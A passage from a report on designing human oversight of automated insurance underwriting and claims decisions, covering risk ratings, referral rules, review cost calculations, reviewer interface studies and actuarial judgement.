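The Opinion does not explain how to turn these criteria into a rating. An expert group's report (EIOPA, 2021) offers one method, which the Opinion draws on as an illustration. The group scores each indicator high, medium or low. For importance to customers, motor, health and home insurance score high, travel insurance medium and mobile phone insurance low. The insurer then judges how severe the harm could be and how likely it is, and combines the two.

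| Likelihood of harm | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium risk | High risk | High risk |
| Medium | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
| Low | Low risk | Low risk | Medium risk |

Insurers choose how much weight to give each indicator, and the group allows a single indicator to make a system high-risk. This is safer than averaging the indicators. For example, a rule that wrongly refuses motor insurance to people with a rare disability affects few customers, so an average could hide the serious harm it does to them.

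The autonomy indicator is partly circular. A system that decides alone scores high and one that only recommends scores medium, but the insurer uses the rating partly to choose between these two roles. It makes more sense to rate every decision as if the model would make it alone. Otherwise, an insurer could lower the rating by adding a reviewer who approves everything.

### Choosing an arrangement for each decision

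A high rating calls for strong safeguards. Having a person review every case is only one option, and it often makes results worse when the model alone outperforms the person. Motor insurance pricing rates high because the cover is compulsory and the model affects every customer. But an underwriter who sees only the application form could rarely improve a quote, so the insurer would do better to have actuaries test the model's prices across groups of customers. The ratings and choices below are illustrations.

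| Decision | Impact | Arrangement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a £90 claim for a broken phone | Low | Straight-through processing | A review would cost a large part of the claim |
| Quote for motor insurance | High | Automated decision, with regular tests of the whole model | A reviewer seldom knows anything the model doesn't |
| Pay an £8,000 claim for storm damage | Medium | Human on the loop, with a day's delay before payment | A handler can stop a suspicious payment |
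| Refuse life cover on medical grounds | High | Human in the loop | An underwriter can ask the doctor about an unclear letter |
| Insure a chemical plant | High | An underwriter decides, with the model's advice | The insurer has little data, and a surveyor has seen the site |

Insurers can change which cases go to a person over time. EIOPA's expert group recommends human oversight during the early stages of using software that reads claim forms and photographs, even where small claims may need little oversight later. The group also wants insurers to reassess the risk after choosing their safeguards, which gives them a chance to notice that a planned review is too weak for the decision.

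### Four referral rules and how they fail

An insurer can refer a case to a person when the model is uncertain, the case is unlike the model's training data, the sum is large, or the decision is adverse.

An obvious first criterion for referring a case is the model's uncertainty. A fraud system might pay claims that score below 0.30, deny those above 0.70 and refer the rest to a person. Reviewers then see the cases that the model is most likely to get wrong, provided that its probabilities are accurate, meaning that about 70% of the claims that score 0.70 are fraudulent.

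Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, tested a more careful way of setting the two cut-offs. In conformal prediction, the system uses past cases to work out which of the two answers it can't rule out for a new case. If one answer remains, the system acts on it. If both or neither remain, a person decides. Singh and colleagues aimed to keep the right answer among those remaining in 90% of cases, and tried the method on 15 datasets, including some on loan defaults and card fraud but none on insurance.

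The standard method met its overall target but failed on the rare cases that mattered most. On average, the list included the right answer for only 30.5% of these cases, and in data on lorry parts it did so for under 1% of the failures. An insurer could easily miss this problem. Suppose 200 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and a system's list includes the right answer for 8,950 of the 9,800 honest claims and 50 of the fraudulent ones. The system reaches 90% overall, but only 25% for fraud. The 30.5% and 1% figures may exaggerate the danger, because they count an empty list as wrong even though that case would go to a person.

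Setting a separate target for rare cases raised the average from 30.5% to 92.2%, but it also raised the share of cases referred to a person from 12.5% to 38.3%. A version designed to reduce the cost of errors referred 71.9%, a rate at which an insurer would decide only about 28% of its claims automatically.

Even the best cut-offs miss cases where the model is confident and wrong. A score reflects how clearly a case fits the patterns in the model's data, and the data may be false or incomplete. If software misreads "no history of cancer" as a history of cancer, the model may recommend a refusal with 98% confidence. A fraudster who has learned what honest claims look like will get a low fraud score. Neither case reaches a reviewer, although a person who opened the file might spot the problem at once.

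Referring unfamiliar cases helps with some of these errors. A model trained on ordinary bakeries may be confident about one that also charges hundreds of scooter batteries overnight, even though its training data included no such fire risk. Singh and colleagues treat an empty list as a warning of such a case. However, with only two possible answers, their list depends entirely on the model's probability and is empty only when that probability is in the middle. If the model gives the unusual bakery a 99% chance of being a good risk, the system will accept it without a referral. An insurer therefore needs a separate measure that compares the details of the application with those of past applications.

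Such a measure will also flag unusual cases that are harmless, so people with uncommon jobs or homes will wait longer for an answer. It will miss changes that don't show up in the files. If courts start awarding twice as much for neck injuries, new neck injury claims will look like the old ones, and the model will undervalue them all.

A limit on the sum sends every claim above a set amount to a person, whatever the model's confidence score, so reviewers see the cases where a single mistake would cost most. EIOPA's expert group considers human oversight necessary above certain thresholds when software reads claim documents or images. But if a system wrongly cuts £40 from each of 50,000 small claims, customers lose £2 million and the limit sends none of those claims to a reviewer. Fraudsters who discover a £2,000 limit can claim £1,950. The software may also misread a £15,000 claim as £1,500,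 which would keep it below the limit, so the rule should use the amount the customer entered.

Referring every adverse decision to a person gives customers the best protection against confident errors, because a reviewer sees a refusal based on a misread doctor's letter even when the model's confidence score is high. It doesn't catch wrong approvals, such as underpriced policies or fraudulent claims that the system pays. The insurer must also define "adverse" carefully, because a premium of four times the usual price may drive an applicant away as surely as a refusal, yet the system may record it as an acceptance. If 95% of the refusals are right, reviewers will see long runs of correct output, which encourages automation bias.

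The rules have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them. A life insurer might refer every medical refusal, every unfamiliar application and any uncertain acceptance above £500,000 of cover. It should also refer a small random sample of everything else, since that is the only way to find errors that the model makes with high confidence and the rules miss.

Reviewers must be able to keep up with the cases referred to them. Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 applications a year and refers 10%, or 40 each working day, to three reviewers who can each handle 16 a day, or 48 in total. If the share rises to 13%, 52 cases arrive each day and the backlog grows by four. Singh and colleagues suggest moving the cut-offs to refer fewer cases when reviewers reach their limit. This keeps the queue short, but it automates more doubtful cases when human judgement is most needed, such as after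 a storm that has produced thousands of unusual claims.

### When a review pays for itself

Whether a group of cases is worth referring depends on the model's error rate *p* in that group, the reviewer's detection rate *d*, the false override rate *f*, the loss *L* from one error and the cost *c* of one review. In earlier examples, *p* was the probability of fraud.

The model is wrong in a share *p* of the cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *d* of those errors, so the average review saves *p* × *d* × *L*. The model is right in the remaining 1 − *p*, and the reviewer spoils a share *f* of those answers, which costs (1 − *p*) × *f* × *L*. The insurer also pays *c* for the review itself. A review therefore pays when

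*p* × *d* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *L* + *c*.

This assumes that both kinds of error cost the same, so that wrongly refusing a good applicant does as much damage as wrongly accepting a bad one. Rearranging gives the error rate above which a review pays:

*p* > (*f* × *L* + *c*) / ((*d* + *f*) × *L*).

Suppose an insurer handles 100,000 applications and its model gets 4% of them wrong. Reviewers correct 60% of the errors in the cases they review and wrongly change 2% of the correct decisions. An error costs £500 and a review costs £15. The break-even error rate is (£10 + £15) / £310, or about 8%. Since the model's error rate is half that, reviewing every application loses money.

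Suppose half of the model's errors fall in the 10% of applications where its predictions are least certain. This group then has 2,000 errors in 10,000 cases, an error rate of 20%, so reviewing it is well worth the effort.

| Applications reviewed | Detection rate | Saved by corrections | Lost to wrong overrides | Cost of reviews | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 60% | £1,200,000 | £960,000 | £1,500,000 | −£1,260,000 |
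| Least certain 10,000 | 60% | £600,000 | £80,000 | £150,000 | +£370,000 |
| Least certain 10,000 | 15% | £150,000 | £80,000 | £150,000 | −£80,000 |

In the last row, automation bias cuts the detection rate to 15%. The insurer refers the same cases and pays the same reviewers, but a gain of £370,000 becomes a loss of £80,000. With these figures, the review needs a detection rate of at least 23% to cover its cost.

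Even the profitable review corrects only 1,200 of the model's 4,000 errors, or 30%. Nobody reviews the 2,000 errors in cases where the model was confident. To test whether half of the errors are in the uncertain group, the insurer could check a random 1,000 of the other 90,000 applications. If they are, the sample should contain about 22 errors. The insurer would have to check it more thoroughly than in the usual review, because reviewers who catch 60% of errors would find only about 13.

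The gain also depends on reviewers judging the uncertain cases as accurately as they judge the rest. These cases may be hard for people too, as complex loans were in the car-lending trial. If the false override rate for these cases were 10% instead of 2%, the gain would fall to £50,000.

The formula also shows how large a case must be to justify a review. At an error rate of 4%, 1,000 reviews correct 24 errors and create about 19, so reviewing every case pays only if an error costs more than £3,125. At 3%, the same number of reviews corrects 18 errors and still creates about 19. Reviews then add slightly more errors than they remove, so no case is large enough to justify one. When a model is very accurate, referring large cases to a person therefore helps only if reviewers take more care over them than over ordinary ones.

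Singh and colleagues derived a similar break-even cost for a review, and found that referral saved money as long as reviewers were wrong in fewer than 18% of cases. No reviewers took part, so they assumed a range of error rates. The size of the saving is also uncertain, because they give two figures, 0.340 and 0.510, for the average cost of the main alternative, an automatic cut-off that takes the costs of errors into account.

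### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation can't overrule a legal duty to have a person decide. Nor does it count the value of a hearing to the customer.

It also ignores who suffers from the errors. If 1,500 of the 2,000 confident errors were wrongful refusals in one poor district, the total would be the same as if the errors were spread evenly. The insurer should therefore compare error rates between groups of customers as well as between levels of certainty, and may decide to refer a group's refusals to a person even when the reviews lose money.

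When the two kinds of error have different costs, *L* needs two values. Suppose an insurer reviews a group of refusals, 20% of which are wrong. A wrongful refusal costs the insurer £300 in lost profit, and a wrongful acceptance costs it £2,000 in claims. With the same reviewers, the average review saves £36 and costs £47 (£32 in wrong overrides and £15 in time), so the insurer loses £11. If it also counts £700 of harm to each applicant it wrongly refuses, the average saving rises to £120, which is more than the £47 cost. As with the fraud threshold, someone has to decide how much the customer's loss matters.

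An average can also be misleading when disasters are rare. Most errors in a commercial portfolio might cost a few thousand pounds, while one overlooked chemical store could cost £20 million. An insurer should do the calculation separately for such risks, though it will have few past errors from which to estimate *p*.

### Straight-through underwriting that refers missing facts

Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*, built a system that accepts, rejects or refers small firms applying for a package of business insurance. The system uses retrieval: it searches the insurer's written guidelines for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, so that the model can apply the guidelines instead of relying on what it learned in training.

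The system uses three AI agents. The first accepts clear cases, rejects clear violations and passes on the rest. The second identifies what is missing and looks for it, searching the guidelines for rules and outside records for facts. The third combines facts where a rule requires it. For example, the guidelines might require a grocery to occupy less than 5,000 square feet, while the applicant reports that groceries take up half of a 12,000-square-foot building. The third agent calculates that the grocery occupies 6,000 square feet and returns the case to the first, which rejects it. If a fact needed for the decision is unavailable, the case goes to an underwriter.

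Richardson and colleagues used AI to write a 143-page guidebook and 635 applications from 127 types of business. People checked the applications and the right answers. The researchers compared the full system with a single model and with a model with only retrieval. The results below are for GPT-5.2.

| Type of application | Single model | Model with retrieval | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets every rule | 96.9% | 95.3% | 100.0% |
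| Plainly breaks one rule | 84.3% | 83.5% | 81.9% |
| Requires combining facts | 70.1% | 66.1% | 78.0% |
| Missing fact is in outside records | 80.3% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| Missing fact is unavailable | 56.7% | 53.5% | 84.3% |
| All applications | 77.6% | 76.9% | 86.5% |

Retrieval alone did not help overall. The largest gain came from adding an explicit step to detect missing facts. Referring the cases flagged by this step is a promising rule because it doesn't rely on the model's confidence, and the reviewer learns what to look for. An underwriter who knows that the floor area is missing can ring the broker and add information that was unavailable to the model.

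The rule still failed in about 20 of the 127 cases where the fact was unavailable, presumably because the system decided without it. The full system was also slightly worse than a single model at spotting plain violations. A fixed rule might catch these more reliably once the software had extracted the relevant fact. Accuracy alone doesn't show how serious these mistakes were, because needlessly referring a forbidden business costs a few pounds, while insuring it could cost thousands.

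The test also can't show how often the system would turn away a good but complicated business. Only 127 applications deserved acceptance, the same number as in the category that met every rule, so apparently none of the harder ones did. A system that rejected or referred everything complicated would therefore have scored well. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that invented applications are simpler than real ones. They also say that no single boundary between deciding and referring is always best, because the right choice depends on what each mistake, review and delay costs the insurer.

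### An underwriting agent with a critic

*Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (Roy and Singh, 2026) describes a system that sends every case to a person. An AI agent reads the documents and drafts a recommendation to insure, decline or refer. A second agent, the critic, checks each claim against the documents, lists problems and tests the draft against an imagined difficulty. The first agent revises its draft once, and an underwriter then accepts, changes or rejects it. In one case, a restaurant stated in its application that it served no alcohol, but the attached menu listed cocktails. The critic found this contradiction after the first agent had missed it.

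Roy and Singh tested the design on 500 cases for which experienced underwriters had agreed on the right answer. The critic raised the accuracy of the AI's recommendations from 92% to 96%, and the AI would have insured 5 bad risks instead of 18. Accuracy rose most on complex cases, from 85% to 93%, and only from 98% to 99% on simple ones. The critic caught 87% of the genuine problems, and 12% of its objections were mistaken.

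The critic added 26 cents and five minutes to each case. When *c* is this small, a check can be worthwhile even if the model makes few errors, as long as the check corrects more errors than it creates. Here the critic reduced errors from about 40 to 20.

The critic also improved referral. In 20 cases from unfamiliar types of business, the agent deferred to a person in only four when it worked alone and in all 20 when it worked with the critic. With so few cases, the true rate at which the agent with the critic fails to defer could still be as high as about one in six.

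The critic and the agent it checked both used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they may miss the same problems. In one case, both missed that a nursery on the premises triggered a special rule. A critic built on a different model might be less likely to make the same errors as the agent, but Roy and Singh did not test one. They used carefully prepared cases under one insurer's guidelines, and describe their figures as an upper limit on what an insurer should expect in practice.

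The 96% measures the AI's recommendations, not the underwriters' final decisions. Roy and Singh warn that underwriters may rely on the system too much, but they don't report how often underwriters caught wrong recommendations or overrode correct ones. The remaining errors have already passed a critic's review, and they reach the underwriter with reasons and citations attached. If 4% of recommendations are wrong and underwriters wrongly override 2% of the correct ones, they must correct at least 48% of the wrong ones to avoid increasing the total number of errors.

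## Designing a review in which people can disagree with the model

An underwriter is more likely to correct a wrong recommendation if the screen, the workload and the rules make it practical to disagree. Insurers control all three. Researchers have tested several ways of designing them, though mostly on people outside insurance.

### Judging the case before seeing the model's answer

A reviewer can see the model's answer along with the file, or record a judgement before seeing the answer. Making the reviewer judge first is one kind of cognitive forcing, which means adding a step that pushes people to think about a case instead of accepting a suggestion.

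In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three kinds of cognitive forcing with ordinary AI advice in an experiment with 199 online workers. The workers looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see them.

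| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing helped workers resist wrong suggestions, though they still did much worse on those meals than workers with no AI. It did not improve overall accuracy. A 19-point gain on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong should have raised overall accuracy by nearly 5 points, but it rose by only 1, which implies that forcing made workers about 5 points less accurate when the AI was right. The three designs did not differ detectably, so an insurer might reasonably choose the cheapest. Workers found them more complex than ordinary advice, and people who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most.

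A newer experiment found a clearer gain. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, gave student teachers classroom scenarios and asked them to choose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI recommendations were misleading. When the recommendation was misleading, students who saw it before judging copied both its plan and its reason 47% of the time, compared with 26% for those who judged first. Judging first also raised the share of fully correct answers from 37% to 54%. When the recommendation was right, the two groups did about equally well (66% for those who saw it first and 65% for those who judged first).

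Insurance models are wrong far less than half the time, so judging first offers fewer chances to correct errors. If a model is wrong on 4 cases in 100, Yan's figures imply that judging first would gain about 0.6 correct answers on those 4 and lose about 1 on the other 96. The gains and losses would be equal at an error rate of about 6%. The one-point loss may be due to chance, but the calculation suggests keeping this step for groups of cases where the model errs often or where following a wrong answer would be especially costly.

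Professionals who judge a case before seeing the model's advice may also ignore good advice. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who judged first agreed with it 65% of the time, and those who saw the flags immediately agreed 71% of the time. Those who judged first agreed less often both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, and they changed their minds on only about 5% of disagreements. The AI alone was right on 94% of findings, while both groups of radiologists were right on about 90%. The experiment had only eight radiologists in one group and 11 in the other, too few to detect small differences in accuracy.

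In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 298 people to predict which university students would drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was right about 11 of 15 students. Making their own prediction before seeing the advice raised participants' odds of accepting wrong advice by about 58%, the opposite of what designers hope for. This result may differ from Yan's because participants received a flat fee and had no real stake in the answer. Another possible reason is that Yan's scenarios contained evidence against the misleading advice, so students who had already read them carefully had grounds to reject it. A table of grades and family details may give people fewer grounds to do so.

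Hiding the model's answer achieves little if the reviewer can guess it. Suppose an insurer sends an underwriter only the applications that the model would refuse on medical grounds. She then knows the model's answer before opening a file. The insurer could mix in applications that the model would accept, which it should be sampling anyway to find errors the model makes with high confidence.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a person and an AI assess each case independently, and a person approves the final choice without the AI's influence. This arrangement did better than giving people AI advice with explanations, except when the people were no more accurate than a coin flip.

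An insurer could apply the idea by accepting any answer the underwriter and the model agree on, and sending disagreements to a second underwriter who sees neither answer. If the model is right 90% of the time, each underwriter is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the final answer will be right about 93% of the time. The second underwriter would read 26% of the files. The gain shrinks if all three tend to make the same mistakes.

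### Scores, categories and calibrated coarsening

When the reviewer does see the model's output, it can be an exact score, a category or a recommendation. Calibrated coarsening replaces the score with a few categories, with boundaries chosen to improve people's decisions.

Giving people less information can help when they use the full information badly. Suppose an underwriter trusts her own impressions too much. She approves a loan that the model gives a 90% chance of repayment but refuses one at 55%, even though approving it is the better decision. If the screen shows only "above 50%" for each, the two predictions look the same. She may then approve both, because most loans in that category are repaid.

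Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) show mathematically in *Calibrated Coarsening* that the best single boundary is often close to the score at which a person who knew only the score would switch from one decision to the other. When both kinds of error are equally bad, that score is 50%. In the earlier fraud example, where denying an honest claim was four times as bad as paying a fraudulent one, it is an 80% probability of fraud.

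A test of the idea involved 149 loan officers, underwriters and processors with an average of 12 years' experience. Each judged 50 simplified applications from a real lender and received a bonus for every correct decision.

| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The model's exact probability of repayment | 70% |
| Whether the probability was above 30% | 69% |
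| Whether it was above 50% | 74% |
| Whether it was above 70% | 67% |

Only the 50% boundary gave a clear improvement, so an insurer that picks round numbers for its red, amber and green bands may gain nothing. Specialists with the 50% message also decided about 7% faster than those with the exact probability. But the model alone would have been right 82% of the time. The specialists had no useful information that was missing from the model, so the experiment tested whether they would follow a model more accurate than they were and could not show whether they would catch its mistakes.

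Categories can make it harder for a reviewer to use new evidence correctly. Suppose a handler denies claims with a fraud probability above 50%. The model gives one claim 55% and another 95%, and for each she finds a receipt that is four times as likely to accompany an honest claim as a fraudulent one. The receipt divides the odds of fraud by four, which lowers the probability from 55% to 23% for the first claim and from 95% to 83% for the second. She should pay the first and deny the second, but she cannot tell them apart if the screen shows only "above 50%". An insurer might use several bands, with one boundary at the decision threshold, or let the handler see the exact score after she records the new evidence. Dreyfuss and Hoong did not test either option.

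Offering several answers does not solve the problem either. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI's top two answers when its confidence was low. This improved their accuracy when the AI was right but made no meaningful difference when it was wrong. An underwriter who sees "decline" and "charge double" may not consider offering ordinary terms.

### Explanations that a reviewer can check

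Insurers often add an explanation in the hope that reviewers will spot faulty reasoning, but an explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 27 people to work out the missing panel in visual puzzles. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw an AI's answer. When they also saw its explanation, their accuracy was 49%, but they were more confident.

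The results were very different for verbal logic questions from an American law school entrance test. Cohen and colleagues randomly assigned 80 people to four groups and chose questions so that the AI was right on 60% of them.

| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Detection rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation written by AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
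| Explanation written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

In the verbal test, people who saw the AI's explanations accepted more right answers, corrected more wrong ones, and did better than the AI alone. They still missed more than half of its mistakes. One plausible reason the results differed from those for the puzzles is that a reader can compare a verbal argument with the question sentence by sentence, while a description of shapes is harder to check. However, the explanations in the verbal test also came from a newer model, and each group had only 20 people.

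A legal experiment supports giving people something specific to check. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed cases in which a court may rule against someone who has not responded. They worked through the legal requirements one at a time, with an AI recommendation for each, and caught most of the AI's mistakes. On most requirements, people with the AI's help did better than the AI alone. A claims handler could check a denial the same way, by confirming separately that the policy was in force, that the damage was gradual and that the exclusion applies.

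A link to the exact sentence in the doctor's letter lets an underwriter check the model's reading in a few seconds, although she must still look elsewhere for facts the model missed. A list of factors such as "age +12, medical history +31" gives her little to verify. Adding more text is not enough by itself. *From Text to Trust* (2025) reports that adding analysis written by a language model made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance when people predicted incomes and reoffending.

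### How much time a review needs

Judging first may slow reviewers down. Spillner and colleagues' participants took 19% longer to finish when they judged first (16.4 minutes, compared with 13.8). For the three reviewers in the earlier example, the same slowdown would cut capacity from 48 files a day to about 40, the number they receive on an average day. But Fogliato and colleagues found no increase in time among their radiologists, so an insurer should time its own staff before assuming either result.

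A compulsory delay is easier to budget for. Waiting 30 seconds on each of 40 files takes 20 minutes a day. The delay worked as well as judging first in the meal experiment, but an underwriter can spend it checking her email, and 30 seconds is too short to read a long medical report. The insurer should also remove countdowns, since the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment relied more on the AI when working against one.

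Commercial pressure can shorten a review even when the process allows plenty of time for it, as when a broker wants an answer by noon. Rosanes's *Underwriters say AI is saving time, not improving decisions* reports a June 2026 survey of 350 senior commercial underwriters in the US and UK, in which 38% said pressure to commit to cover quickly reduced the quality of decisions. The survey's publisher sells underwriting software, so it had an interest in finding problems that software could solve.

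### What the reviewer writes down

*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that professionals record an estimate, the main evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100% before the screen shows them any AI output. This would suit reserving and large commercial risks. The proposal is untested, and the paper acknowledges that recording an estimate could make people cling to a wrong one. It would at least preserve the reviewer's independent estimate, which is necessary for testing the reviewer fairly.

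An underwriter who writes her reasons after reading the model's explanation may just paraphrase it. Yan required every student to choose a reason as well as a plan, but those who saw the misleading recommendation first often copied its reason too. Their reasons were correct 41% of the time, compared with 59% for students who judged first.

Many insurers require a reason only when the reviewer disagrees with the model, which makes agreeing less work. In the emissions experiment described earlier, making people do extra work to reject a figure led them to let more errors through. A fairer form would require reviewers to name the document that settled their decision and explain why in one sentence, whether they agree or disagree. If this takes a minute per file, a reviewer with 40 files a day will spend 40 minutes on it. The form should not accept "agree with model" as a reason, or reviewers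 will paste it into every file.

### Who may override, and what it costs them

Even if underwriters may override any recommendation, as in Roy and Singh's system, some insurers will want a manager to approve expensive decisions. This is reasonable if the rule depends on the amount at stake. For example, an underwriter might need a manager's signature to accept more than £500,000 of cover, whether or not the model recommends acceptance. If only overrides need the signature, disagreeing with the model becomes harder, while equally large decisions that follow its recommendation go unchecked.

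Productivity targets can discourage overrides, just as a signature rule can. Suppose a file takes 25 minutes to review and an override adds 15. An underwriter who overrides the model on four files spends an extra hour, enough time to review two more. If her bonus depends on the number of files she closes, she has a reason to agree with the model. The insurer could make agreeing and overriding take about the same time, or give credit for the extra work.

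Setting a target for the override rate would be a mistake. If a model is wrong on 4% of cases and reviewers must override 10%, they will change at least six correct decisions in every hundred. A low target encourages them to approve the model's errors. It makes more sense to judge reviewers on the quality of a sample of their decisions, including cases where they agreed with the model. The sample should include plenty of refusals, because wrongful ones are rarely discovered.

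Some reviewers need help to disagree with the model well. Fogliato and colleagues found that radiologists who made their own judgement before seeing the AI's were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. An insurer could send important disagreements to a colleague automatically. Swiss Re's *AI in Life & Health underwriting and claims* suggests structured challenge, such as appointing a devil's advocate, but gives no figures on how well it works. The devil's advocate should challenge the model as well as the underwriter, because challenging only the underwriter would make agreeing with the model more attractive.

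### Losing the skill to disagree

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that people who supervise automated industrial plants, like those in Licklider's "semi-automatic" systems, get the tasks that designers could not automate, which are often the hardest. Operators lose their skill because they no longer practise the routine work, yet they must take over when something unusual goes wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because people so rarely have to step in.

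Underwriting has the same problem. Trainees used to learn what a normal shop looks like by pricing hundreds of them. If software now prices the ordinary shops, a trainee's first file may be a shop with an unusual fire risk, with little to compare it to. Dreyfuss and Hoong found that less experienced loan specialists did worse alone but gained more from AI help. Insurers may therefore be most tempted to give the model to inexperienced underwriters, who most need practice without it.

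In the survey that Rosanes reports, 44% of underwriters put the loss of senior judgement among their top three worries. Only 8% said their firm was investing in coaching and passing on knowledge over the next 12 to 18 months, the lowest of ten areas, while 52% said it was investing in automating the whole workflow. The question concerned the work between receiving an application and issuing a quote, so it may have missed general training budgets. Respondents may not have known all of their firm's plans.

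The most direct way for people to keep their skill is to decide some cases without the model. Suppose an underwriter decides one case this way each working day (250 a year), and gets 20% wrong when the model would get 10% wrong. That adds 25 errors a year, which cost £12,500 at £500 each. The insurer can avoid most of this cost by having her decide first, then comparing her answer with the model's before any decision takes effect.

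Old cases provide faster feedback than live ones. An underwriter can price a factory from a ten-year-old file and learn the same afternoon what claims followed. A senior colleague can then explain which details mattered. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical article, recommends training clinicians with simulations in which the AI is deliberately wrong. Insurers could do the same with past applications and also place deliberate errors among live cases to test their reviewers.

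### A referral screen before and after redesign

In a hypothetical example, a 46-year-old woman applies for £400,000 of life insurance. Software misreads "no history of cancer" in her doctor's letter as a history of cancer, and the model recommends refusing her application.

| Part of the review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First view | A red banner says "Decline, 98% confidence" | The application, the doctor's letter, outside records and the relevant guidelines, with no recommendation |
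| First action | Click "approve refusal" | Record a decision, the document that supports it and a confidence level |
| Model's output | Exact score | "Above the refusal threshold", with the score available on request |
| Explanation | "Medical history: high impact" | "History of cancer", linked to the sentence in the letter |
| Time | A 40-second countdown | No countdown, and a workload that allows about six minutes |
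| Agreeing | One click | One sentence and a supporting document |
| Overriding | A long form and a manager's signature | The same sentence and document, with a second signature only above £500,000 |
| Productivity target | Files closed | Quality of a sample of agreements and overrides |

On the old screen, the underwriter would have to open another window to find the letter, and would miss her target if she did so often. On the new one, she reads the letter before she sees the model's recommendation. She finds nothing serious in it and records that she would accept the applicant. When the model's answer appears, she follows the link, sees that the model misread the words "no history of cancer" and keeps her decision. Her sentence about the misreading goes to the team that maintains the software, which can look for other letters the model misread in the same way.

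The link matters as much as the order. If she had only skimmed the letter and thought the applicant seemed healthy, the model's answer might have changed her mind. The new screen also lets her find her own mistakes, for instance if the link leads to a diagnosis on page 12 that she overlooked.

Forty referrals take an underwriter four hours at six minutes each, compared with 27 minutes at 40 seconds each. If an insurer cannot spare that much time, it could require a first judgement only for refusals and large sums, or refer fewer cases.

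## Using and recording actuarial judgement on the model itself

A well-designed screen can help an underwriter find a mistake in one file, but in car insurance nobody opens most files. The most important judgements therefore come earlier, when actuaries decide what the model should predict, which data to train it on and whether the insurer should use it.

Suppose a model prices a million car policies a year at an expected claims cost of £400 each, but repair costs have risen, so every estimate is 3% too low. The insurer loses £12 a policy, or £12 million a year, compared with the £370,000 gained by the targeted review of 10,000 uncertain applications in the earlier example. An underwriter reading 10,000 of these quotes would probably notice nothing, because £400 and £412 look equally reasonable for one driver. An actuary can see the gap by comparing total claims with the total forecast.

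A mistake in this kind of judgement also affects every customer the model prices. Reviewers make different errors on different files, and some offset each other in the total, but an actuary who wrongly adds 3% to the model's prices overcharges a million customers by the same proportion.

### Choosing the data, the target and the rating factors

A model's target is the quantity it learns to predict. If an insurer trains a fraud model on claims that its handlers denied in the past, the model learns which claims handlers deny, including honest ones they wrongly suspected. Training it on proven fraud would fit the purpose better, but proven cases are fewer and include only the frauds that somebody discovered. The Actuary gives the example of a model designed to retain customers, which may keep them in policies that no longer suit them. Its performance figures would still look good, because it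 does retain customers.

Choosing the data means judging how closely the future will resemble the past. A motor insurer might give 2020 less weight because people drove less during the lockdowns. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which sets actuarial standards in the UK, covers models in *Technical Actuarial Guidance* (2024). In one example, an actuary tests how much a mortality forecast changes with the weight given to deaths during the pandemic.

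Actuaries also limit the rating factors, which are the customer characteristics that affect the price. In the FRC's motor insurance example, the actuary leaves out factors that would discriminate directly or indirectly, and writes down why each item in a new source of data should cause more or fewer claims. Writing down the reasons helps to exclude coincidences, although people can invent a plausible explanation for almost any pattern. Removing a factor does not always remove its influence, because a postcode may partly reveal a driver's ethnicity. The actuary therefore checks the results for different groups, using data that was not used to build the model.

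Suppose two equally large groups of drivers cost £330 and £270 per driver, and the model predicts £300 for both. The total is right, but the cheaper group subsidises the more expensive one. If the model predicts £330 and £270 instead, it is accurate for both groups, but one group now pays £60 more than the other, which may be unlawful or unfair depending on who belongs to it. The FRC's actuary checks for both problems. She can correct an inaccurate forecast by changing the model, but she reports price differences to the committee that approves the pricing, which decides whether they are acceptable.

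### Choosing a model and deciding when to stop using it

A less accurate model is sometimes the better choice. In another of the FRC's examples, an actuary compares four complex pricing models with the insurer's existing generalised linear model (GLM), a formula that combines a separate effect for each rating factor.

| Rank for accuracy | Model | How easy to explain after further analysis | How easy to understand by itself |
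|---|---|---|---|
| First | Model 1 | Fairly easy | Hard |
| Second | Model 4 | Fairly easy | Fairly easy |
| Third | Model 2 | Easy | Hard |
| Fourth | Model 3 | Easy | Fairly easy |
| Fifth | Existing GLM | Easy | Easy |

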